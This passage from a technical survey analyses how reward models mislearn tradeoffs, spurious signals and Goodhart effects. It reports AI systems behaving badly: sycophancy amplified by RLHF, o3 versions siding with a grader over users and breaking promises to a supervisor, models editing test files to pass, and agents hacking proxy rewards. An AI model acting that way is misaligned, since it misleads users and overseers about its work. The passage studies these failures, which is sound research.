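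Their explanation is that agreeing pairs eventually stop changing the policy, because the expected update is zero once the policy's preference matches every objective's. On a conflict pair, the policy can't match every objective. If one objective favours the first response with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the policy must differ from at least one of them by 0.35 or more. This guarantees an update, which may not be an improvement.

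The studies differ in how they choose pairs and what they measure, so they don't settle how many conflict pairs to include. But discarding all of them is a mistake if the goal is to learn the tradeoff.

### How noise can hide the difference

People often disagree about which of two options is better. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on close to 80% of 300 pairs, compared with 60–75% in other work. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of comparisons between graphic designs, a randomly chosen rater matched the majority of a five-person panel 74% of the time.

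Noise in preference labels makes it hard to distinguish two scores that disagree on only about 5% of comparisons. Suppose the signals X and Y, measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.9, and labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward of 2X + Y. The true reward then predicts about 87.5% of their choices, and X + 2Y predicts about 86.6%. The gap is less than one percentage point because the scores disagree mainly about close calls, where labellers pick the truly better response only 59% of the time.

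Someone who could compare both scores would need about 2,300 labelled pairs before the expected gap in accuracy reached two standard errors. Developers usually have only the proxy, so they would see an accuracy of 86.6% without knowing that 87.5% was possible.

Researchers can also easily blame too much of a reward model's error on noisy labels. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models based on ten language models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, whose labels they describe as weak and noisy. Using text alone, every model scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four measured signals (length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84, so at least some of the apparent noise was predictable.

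### The UltraFeedback experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how correlation affects reward models that learn from text. They calculated the labels from UltraFeedback's ratings, using a true reward of one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. The labels had no noise except for ties, which they labelled at random.

The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 between the two signals' differences. They then tested each trained model on 15,000 new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on 15,000 conflict pairs with a correlation of −0.8. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

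| Training correlation | Accuracy, familiar correlation | Accuracy, conflict pairs only | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on familiar data fell by only 1.7 points, which a developer could easily overlook. Accuracy on conflict pairs fell by 6.7 points. Since guessing would get 50%, the models lost nearly half their advantage over chance on these pairs.

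The shifted test contains no easy pairs, so it is harder than an ordinary change in correlation. This probably explains much of the 4.8-point gap for the model trained on uncorrelated signals. The drop within the conflict-pair column shows the effect of the training correlation most clearly, because that column uses the same kind of test for every model.

The correlation in the third row is close to UltraFeedback's natural correlation of 0.63, so developers who sampled pairs from this dataset without controlling the correlation could expect a similar loss.

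Even the best model learned the true reward poorly. If differences in instruction-following and truthfulness were normally distributed and uncorrelated, always choosing the response that follows instructions better would match the true reward on about 80% of conflict pairs. That rule ignores truthfulness, yet it would probably have beaten all four models. The models' main difficulty seems to have been recognising the two qualities in the text, and correlated training data made it worse.

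### Combinations missing from the data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain the result with a condition from causal inference called positivity. To learn a treatment's effect without assuming a formula for that effect, researchers need data on every treatment they want to make predictions about. Here, the treatment is a prompt with two responses. No dataset can include every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the condition to features of the texts. Every combination of prompt features and response features must have some chance of appearing in the data. The features must also capture everything that affects the reward.

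If these conditions and standard assumptions about how the labels arise hold, the average choice on pairs with the same features predicts the choice on a new pair. This average can't be computed for a combination of features that never appears in the data. One of the paper's examples is a response that is both complete and succinct, which is rare because completeness usually takes more words. A dataset might include many long, complete responses and many short, incomplete ones, yet provide little evidence of how much completeness people would give up for brevity.

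These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the paper notes. A linear reward needs much weaker conditions, since it can score combinations that never appeared in training. But this relies on each point of a signal being worth the same everywhere. If people stop caring about truthfulness when a response ignores their request, the linear prediction will be wrong for a response rated 5 for truthfulness and 1 for following the request, and only data near that combination would reveal the error.

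### Would more data settle the weights?

A correlation of 0.9 still leaves some conflict pairs, so a large enough dataset should reveal the tradeoff. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar agree that this holds for any imperfect correlation. Their training sets don't strictly violate positivity, and they describe the loss of accuracy as a statistical problem that would disappear with unlimited data.

The objection is convincing for two known signals. If the signals are normally distributed, 15,000 pairs include about 2,150 conflict pairs at r = 0.9, compared with 7,500 at r = 0. If the model received both ratings as inputs, 2,150 noise-free conflict pairs would be more than enough to estimate one ratio. Collecting 7,500 conflict pairs at r = 0.9 would take about 52,000 pairs in total, which many developers can afford.

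It is less clear how much data a model needs when it must also learn the signals from text. The experiment used 15,000 pairs throughout, so it doesn't show how quickly more data would close the gap.

Model selection can also favor a model that handles the tradeoff worse. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar kept the version of each model that was most accurate on 2,000 validation pairs with the same correlation as the training data. At r = 0.9, only about 290 of these would be conflict pairs. A version that was 5 points more accurate on conflict pairs and equally accurate on the rest would gain 0.7 points overall. A version that was instead 1 point more accurate on agreeing pairs would score higher and be selected. A larger validation set would measure these accuracies more precisely but wouldn't change which version was selected.

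More data also can't correct weights that are biased by an unmeasured signal, as in the earlier example with Z.

### From known signals to learned features

The calculations with 2X + Y assume that the signals are given and only the weights are unknown. A neural reward model has to learn both, but its last step is usually linear. *HARVE* (2026) describes the standard form as

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

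where x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the list of numbers in the network's final hidden state and w is a list of weights. The models in the UltraFeedback experiment also end this way. A small network converts fixed text representations from the language model Llama-3-8B into 64 features, and a linear layer turns those into a reward.

If h is fixed, the earlier covariance results apply exactly, with the learned features in place of truthfulness and instruction-following. Some models also have a separate linear output for each rated quality. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) analyses one such model, in which all the outputs share the same features. Any weighted sum of those outputs is a linear function of the features, so one final layer can represent any fixed tradeoff between the qualities.

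The analogy weakens when training changes h as well. If truthfulness and instruction-following nearly always rise together, a network can fit most comparisons with a single feature for general quality. No choice of final weights could then recover the tradeoff, because the features don't distinguish truthfulness from instruction-following. Linear regression on two measured signals can't fail in this way unless the signals are perfectly correlated.

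Comparisons that include enough conflicts between attributes may prevent this. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) represents each of many attributes as a set of weights on shared components of a reward model. The weights for scientific rigour correlated at −0.46 with those for chat and −0.35 with those for storytelling, so the model could represent rigour as partly opposed to both.

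The final weights, w, also don't reliably show what a neural model responds to. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, found that in two production reward models, a component's direct contribution along w did not predict how much the reward changed when researchers intervened on that component. Developers therefore can't infer a model's tradeoff from its last layer and have to test the model on responses that differ in known ways.

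*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains models on ties, pairs that match in the content people care about, to reduce reliance on features that predict preferences only by coincidence. A linear theory is used to identify the most useful ties. To test how well the theory works for a nonlinear model, the researchers scrambled the features with a fixed nonlinear transformation, so that the theory no longer strictly applied, and trained a neural reward model on the result. With 500 ties, selection methods based on the theory still raised accuracy on an adversarial test by about 7.5 percentage points over the baseline.

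That result and the UltraFeedback experiment suggest that the linear analysis can predict the direction of an effect in a neural model. The exact figures from the linear analysis, such as the 19-fold growth in the gap when r goes from 0.9 to −0.9, apply only when the features are fixed.

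## When the reward credits a signal nobody values

A proxy can give the wrong relative weights to two things people want, as X + 2Y does. It can also reward a signal whose correct weight is zero. Suppose people judge responses only by their quality, and the better responses in the training data also tend to be longer. Length is then a spurious signal, because it helps predict which response people chose even though nobody chose a response for its length.

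### How a learner comes to credit length

When Bradley-Terry training starts with all weights at zero, its first step moves each weight in proportion to the average difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose length has no influence on anyone's choice, quality and length are measured in standard deviations, and the differences between paired responses are normally distributed with a correlation of r. The average difference in length between chosen and rejected responses is then r times the average difference in quality. If r is 0.5, length gets half as much weight as quality after the first step.

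In later steps, once quality has some weight, the pairs in which a shorter response won bring the weight on length back down. That weight returns to zero if quality is one of the measured signals, labellers choose with Bradley-Terry noise, nothing penalises large weights, and there is enough data and training.

These conditions often fail. If the true weights in the earlier ridge regression example had been 1 on quality and 0 on length, the penalty would have produced learned weights of 0.725 and 0.225. An unmeasured signal can also shift credit to length, just as Z shifted credit to X and Y earlier. For example, people may value depth even though nobody measures it. If length has a correlation of 0.5 with depth and none with the measured signals, regression gives length half of depth's true weight. Finally, labellers may favour longer responses without meaning to, which builds credit for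 length into the choices themselves.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, identify two channels through which direct preference optimisation learns a spurious signal. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarises both. The first is an average difference in the spurious signal between chosen and rejected responses, which training picks up from the first step. The second is leakage through the correlation between the spurious signal and the valued ones. Balancing the data so that chosen and rejected responses have the same average length removes only the first channel.

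Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) say in a forum post about this work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, that the effect persists with unlimited data and no wrong labels. This is consistent with the case in which the weight on length returns to zero, because labels that are always right behave differently from noisy ones. When every label is right, larger weights always fit better, so a penalty or a limit on training determines where the weights stop. Length can still have some credit at that point, because it widens the average gap between the chosen and rejected scores.

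A small spurious weight does little harm on ordinary responses. A score with weights of 0.725 on quality and 0.225 on length correlates with true quality at 0.99 when r is 0.9, and at 0.96 when quality and length are unrelated. Extreme responses are the danger, because about 3.2 extra standard deviations of length offset a loss of one standard deviation of quality, and training on this score may make a model's responses longer much more easily than it makes them better.

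### Robots that learned from comparisons

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues gave an early controlled demonstration with three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

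Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements. They trained a neural reward model on these comparisons, then trained one robot policy on the learned reward and another on the true one. The reward model's inputs included everything needed to determine the true reward, along with irrelevant signals. In Reacher, for example, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the control action, but the inputs also included the arm's joint angles and rotation speeds.

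| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | True return, trained on learned reward | True return, trained on true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

The policies failed despite being well optimised for the learned reward. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 45.0 under that reward, while the successful policy averaged only 3.4. The trained policy folded up the arm and spun it very fast. States with high reward in the training data had slightly higher rotation speeds, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy then spun the arm far faster than was common in that data.

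When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant signals from Reacher one group at a time, the policy's performance improved almost linearly, which is good evidence that those signals caused the failure. Removing irrelevant signals didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved a signal that people do value. Most training movements approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, and it scored a spoon behind the person's head higher than one at the mouth.

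Test accuracy predicted these failures poorly. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. With two kinds of simulated labelling error, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse.

Hiding a valued signal also greatly reduced success. In a separate Feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included everything that mattered, but only 4% when they left out information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information interfered with learning the reward but barely affected the robot's ability to do the task.

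Tien and colleagues chose tasks that exhibit this failure, so their results show how badly a highly accurate reward can fail, but not how often this happens. They also used synthetic comparisons.

Later work looked for measurements that would give more warning. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested reward models for simulated robots on pairs in which the training correlations no longer held. Accuracy on these pairs correlated at 0.92 with the success of the resulting policies. On one task that involved picking up an object, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model got only 54% of these pairs right, barely better than guessing. For language models, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found that rewording responses without changing their meaning could reverse a reward model's preference, and attributed this to features that predict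 people's choices but are easily disturbed.

### When more training lowers acceptance

The formula r = αq + (1 − α)s splits a reward into a response's true acceptability, q, and a spurious feature, s. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* uses it to show how a reward that looks informative can make a model worse. The example has three possible responses to one prompt, with α = 0.6.

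| Response | Starting probability | Acceptability, q | Spurious feature, s | Reward, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Among the starting model's responses, the reward correlates with acceptability at 0.88. Response 3 is the worst response but has the highest reward. It is too rare to affect the correlation much.

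If training fully optimises the reward with a KL penalty of strength β, the new probability of each response is proportional to

starting probability × e^(r/β)

We can use this to calculate what happens as the penalty weakens.

| Penalty strength, β | Probability of response 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
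| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

Training helps at first because it mostly replaces response 2 with response 1. Once response 2 has almost disappeared, the only choice left is between responses 1 and 3, which the reward ranks in the wrong order. Average acceptability only improves as β is lowered to 0.03, but it falls below the starting model's when β drops below about 0.008.

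The example depends on response 3 having a higher reward than response 1. If response 3's reward were 0.61 instead of 0.64, stronger optimisation would lead to response 1 and an acceptability of 0.9. A spurious signal therefore does the most damage when a bad response has enough of it to outscore every good one.

### Sycophancy

A language model is sycophantic when it endorses a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. Agreement is often harmless or right, since many users' beliefs are true. But a reward model that learns to reward agreement itself will also reward it when the user is wrong.

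Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes this worse. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For a given prompt, fully optimising a reward r with a KL penalty of strength β changes the rate of agreement by

covariance of A and e^(r/β) / average of e^(r/β)

where both quantities are calculated over the starting model's responses. Sycophancy on that prompt rises if and only if the covariance is positive. When optimisation is weak, this reduces to a comparison of averages: agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

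Suppose 20% of the starting model's responses agree with the false belief, each earns 0.5 more reward than a correction, and β is 1. Training raises the share to 29%. If only 1% of the starting responses agree, the same reward raises it to 1.6%. A biased reward therefore has little effect on a model that is confident of the right answer, at least until optimisation becomes strong. Then a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh a lower average, as response 3 did in the previous example.

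The bias comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. If labellers' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreement has the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of choosing the agreeing response, averaged over these pairs, are positive. A majority for agreement isn't enough. Suppose labellers choose agreement 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is much better. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so correction has a slightly higher average reward.

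To measure how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits being unsure. In another, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. Corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreement had the higher average on roughly 30–40%.

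The researchers then used best-of-n selection on ordinary responses from a language model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Part of this result was almost inevitable, because the same kind of score defined the two groups of prompts and selected the responses. But the test does show that a bias measured on responses a different model was instructed to write carries over to ordinary responses. The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

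It is less clear why labellers would favour agreement. They may find it more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. They didn't test this, but developers could by giving the same pairs of responses to other labellers.

### Response length

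Length is the other familiar example. *Selective Tie Learning* cites 2023 work that found reward models often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful.

The HelpSteer counts given earlier show how often verbosity can stand in for helpfulness. The two conflicted in 23% of pairs, so a reward based only on verbosity would have favored the more helpful response in the other 77%.

The correlation of 0.26 between the two ratings gives a rough idea of how much credit verbosity might receive. If labellers chose by helpfulness alone and the differences between responses had the same correlation, the first training step would give verbosity about a quarter of the weight on helpfulness. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the final weight on verbosity would be only about 2.5% of that on helpfulness. An increase of about forty standard deviations in verbosity would then add as much reward as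 an increase of one in helpfulness, so the weight matters only if a model can make its responses extraordinarily long.

These figures are only a guide, because verbosity ratings aren't word counts and extra detail presumably helped make some responses more helpful. This makes length harder to classify than the rotation speed of a robot arm. The right weight for length, as for conciseness, depends on the request, so a reward model that always gave length the same positive weight would sometimes credit it when people don't value it.

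### Agents that learn a goal directly

A spurious signal can also mislead an agent whose reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles competently.

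They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a different goal. Unlike in the robot experiments, the reward was right throughout, and the agent scored badly on it in the new setting. The training levels never separated the coin from the right-hand end, so every policy that reached one reached the other. The two were like the perfectly correlated signals X and Y for which 2X + Y and 10X − 7Y give identical scores.

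The agent still picks up some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

Langosco and colleagues found that separating the two goals in just 2% of training levels, by placing the coin at random, greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

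But an imperfect correlation in training doesn't always stop an agent from learning the proxy. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. Even when they varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner, the agent still headed for the corner, until that region became quite large. In a third game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn such proxies because they are simpler than the real goal or bring rewards more often.

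### Graders against users and developers

Approval from a grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training, can be a spurious signal too. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves just like one that aims for what the developers want. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* similarly argues that behaving well is usually the best way to appear successful in training, but that this changes if a more capable model gains the chance to undermine its overseers.

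In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these goals in four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents about what different parties wanted. One copy learned that the grader wanted one thing and the users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, while another copy learned the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows which party's wishes had more influence.

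Each feature of this design solves a problem the researchers ran into. When the documents described only one party's wishes, models inferred that the other parties agreed. When the researchers stated the wishes in a prompt instead, some models recognised a test and acted on what they inferred the tester wanted.

Most of the experiments used choices of programming style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. When two other parties conflicted, the results changed much less over training, so later versions weren't just more easily influenced by documents in general.

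Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
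|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents. So learning that the grader rewards completion changed little, while learning that it rewards honesty nearly stopped the broken promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent, which would explain why the early version's rate fell in both cases. A test about falsifying reports had similar results.

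The method also identified models known to have exploited graders. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. In one style test, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The method was less reliable for a model the researchers had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

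### What the agent pursued before the goals came apart

If a score with fixed weights ranks (5, 2) above (2, 5) when X and Y later conflict, it also gave X more weight than Y in training, even if no training example showed it. This conclusion is harder to draw about a neural network, because several goals can explain the same choice and the network may not have firmly learned any of them.

The CoinRun agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall the agent could pass through, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached one. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to those values. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies, so no single goal describes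 the whole agent.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which shows that the network generalised more by colour than by shape. The agent never had to choose between the two in training, so the result doesn't show that it had been pursuing yellow things rather than lines.

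The same caution applies to o3. The experiments show that the late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, and that this dependence was much weaker earlier in the run. They don't show that the late version had been thinking about the grader whenever it did well in training. They also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified, since both would side with the grader here.

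Another complication is that a copy trained on the documents is a new model. Conclusions about the original assume that the documents changed only the copy's beliefs about what each party wanted, but Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the copies with the original on a broad range of unrelated prompts. The comparison between early and late versions is more reliable because any bias in the documents affects both, but it still rests on a single training run and mostly on short programming tasks. A weak result would also be hard to interpret, because a model may fail to recall the documents when they are relevant.

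CoinRun's designers could separate the two goals by moving the coin in a few levels. Separating a grader's approval from what the developers want is harder, because when the two conflict in a training example, training rewards the model for doing what the grader approves of.

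## How optimising a proxy changes the correlations

Most of the shifts described so far came from changes to the environment or test data, as when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun or built a test set of conflict pairs. Developers can also cause a shift by using a proxy to select responses or train a policy. This changes which responses appear, and the correlations that made the proxy look accurate may not hold among the new ones.

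### What selection does to the signals

Suppose developers keep only the responses with the highest X + Y, where X and Y are standardised, normally distributed signals with correlation r. The sum X + Y and the difference X − Y are then independent, so selection removes most of the variation in the sum and none of the variation in the difference. In the top 1%, the sum has only 9.7% of its original variance. If k is the share of variance that remains, the correlation between X and Y among the selected responses is

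[k(1 + r) − (1 − r)] / [k(1 + r) + (1 − r)]

| Original correlation, r | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 0.63 | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.63 |
| 0 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.90 |

All the selected responses have a high total, so one that is weaker on X is usually stronger on Y, much as on McClelland's frontier. At UltraFeedback's correlation of 0.63, keeping the top tenth of responses is enough to make the correlation among them negative. Signals that correlate at 0.9 can stay positively correlated under much stricter selection.

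The true objective and the proxy are also less correlated among the selected responses. In the top 1% of responses by X + Y, the correlation between 2X + Y and X + 2Y falls from 0.95 to 0.59 if r was 0.63 before selection, and from 0.99 to 0.89 if r was 0.9.

Selecting by the proxy can still work well. Suppose developers take the top 1% by the proxy, X + 2Y, from a pool with r = 0.63. On average, these responses are 2.2 standard deviations above the mean on X and 2.6 above it on Y. Selecting by the true objective would have given 2.6 on X and 2.2 on Y. The proxy achieves 95% of the possible improvement in the true score, even though its correlation with that score is only 0.69 within the selected group. It is now less useful for choosing among those responses, and anyone who checked it only on them would underestimate how well it had worked on the whole pool.

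### Selecting responses and learning to produce them

Selection works this well because it can only choose among responses the model already produces. In the same pool, about one response in 70 has a proxy score of 6 or more. Responses that score exactly 6 have an average true score of 5.7, with a standard deviation of 0.85. A response at (−2, 4) would also have a proxy score of 6 but a true score of 0. The starting model produces such responses about six billion times less often than balanced ones at (1.8, 2.1), so best-of-n selection will practically never find one.

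In theory, a policy trained with a KL penalty has the same protection. The ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(proxy score/β), so two responses with equal proxy scores keep their relative frequencies. If the signals are normally distributed, the average of X rises by 2.26/β, the average of Y rises by 2.63/β, and their correlation stays at 0.63.

Real training can depart from this ideal. It changes a network's parameters step by step, and the easiest change may raise Y alone, or raise Y while lowering X. For instance, a model might learn to comply with every request, including requests to present false claims as facts. Any change that lowers truthfulness by between half a point and two points for each point of instruction-following it adds will improve the proxy but make the responses worse. A policy can learn such a change despite the original correlation of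 0.63.

The ideal policy isn't safe either if the starting model's responses aren't normally distributed. A few rare responses with extremely high proxy scores can dominate as the penalty weakens, as response 3 did in the earlier three-response example.

### Goodhart's law and the tail of the error

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

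In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out when Goodhart's law holds. They write the measure as the goal plus an error, which they at first assume is independent of the goal. They then examine how the goal changes as selection keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction ranked by the measure. They call the law weak if further selection becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful.

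The effect of optimising a proxy depends mainly on the tail of its error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. Large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution and less rare under an exponential one. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error only divides its probability by a fixed number, so huge errors remain fairly likely.

Suppose the goal's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlates with the measure at 0.9. Without selection, the goal's value averages 0.50. We can calculate how selection affects this average for each kind of error, using one of their power laws, whose density falls with the 3.5th power of the error.

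| Distribution of the error | Average goal, top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Exponential | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Power law | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

With exponential errors, an option that clears a high threshold exceeds it by the same amount on average whether its goal value is high or low. Above that threshold, a higher measure therefore gives no further information about the goal value, and the average goal value stops rising. With power-law errors, an option with a low goal value needs a larger error to clear the threshold, and larger errors tend to overshoot by more. The highest measures then belong disproportionately to options with low goal values. In the limit, the average goal value returns to 0.50, the same as without selection.

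A correlation of 0.9 is possible in each of these cases, so it isn't enough to show that a proxy is safe to optimise hard. With this correlation and power-law errors, the average goal value keeps rising as selection tightens to about the top 10%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more narrowly than the top 49%, which is too strict here because their formulas multiply the error's spread by √12 where they should divide by it.

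If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. When the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between goal and measure approaches 1 under extreme selection. When the error's tail is heavier, selection eventually does harm, though it can take very strong selection to reach that point. In one example, the harm begins only when someone keeps about one option in four million.

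Errors that depend on the goal can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, yet the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit as selection increases, because the error has its heaviest tail where the goal is lowest. They also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much its recommendations will change users' tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure had a goal score of 986, while the highest goal score among the candidates was 56,539.

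### When the error depends on the goal

A proxy with the wrong weights rarely has an independent error. For 2X + Y and X + 2Y, the error is Y − X, and its covariance with the true score is r − 1, which is negative unless the signals are perfectly correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence. They show that if the goal and error are jointly normal, the average goal among options whose measure exceeds a high threshold m is approximately

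(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Under the running example, the fraction becomes (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r), the familiar correlation between the two scores. The true score therefore keeps rising with selection as long as r is above −0.8. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to have a larger variance than the error, which here means r above −0.5, but the result only needs a + c to be positive.

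They call this outcome benign because the true objective keeps improving even as its correlation with the proxy shrinks to zero among the selected options. The first example in this section was benign in this sense, since the top 1% by the proxy were nearly as good as the top 1% by the true objective.

In their harmful example, the goal is exponentially distributed, and the error follows a power law and tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. As the threshold rises, the average goal approaches zero, its minimum. They find that the average falls faster if the error has a lighter tail. This need not contradict the earlier results, because the comparison is at the same threshold, and a lighter tail leaves fewer options above it. The fraction of options that remain shrinks at the same rate as the average goal, so if developers keep a given small fraction, the average goal is about the same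 for every tail in this family.

This suggests that how far a signal can grow matters as well as its weight. Ratings capped at 5 can't produce a heavy-tailed error, however wrong their weights are. Response length and the speed of a robot arm can grow far beyond their usual range, so even a small weight on them can eventually produce a very large error.

### Reward hacking with a positive correlation

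Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises a proxy reward by sacrificing the true one. Pan and colleagues looked for it with nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained agents with networks of very different sizes on each proxy. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies.

In one traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the agent controls some of them. The true objective is a short average commute, while the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but people in the stopped cars could not complete their commutes. In four of the nine cases, behaviour changed abruptly like this at some network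 size, so the change was hard to predict from the results of smaller agents.

Proxies with wrong weights led to lower true reward less often than proxies with other mistakes. Pan and colleagues classed four of the nine proxies as misweighted. In their summary, only one of these, which penalised lane changes too lightly, led to lower true reward, compared with four of the other five. But in the Atari game, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training eventually lowered true reward as well. Nine hand-built proxies are too few to estimate how often wrong weights lower true reward.

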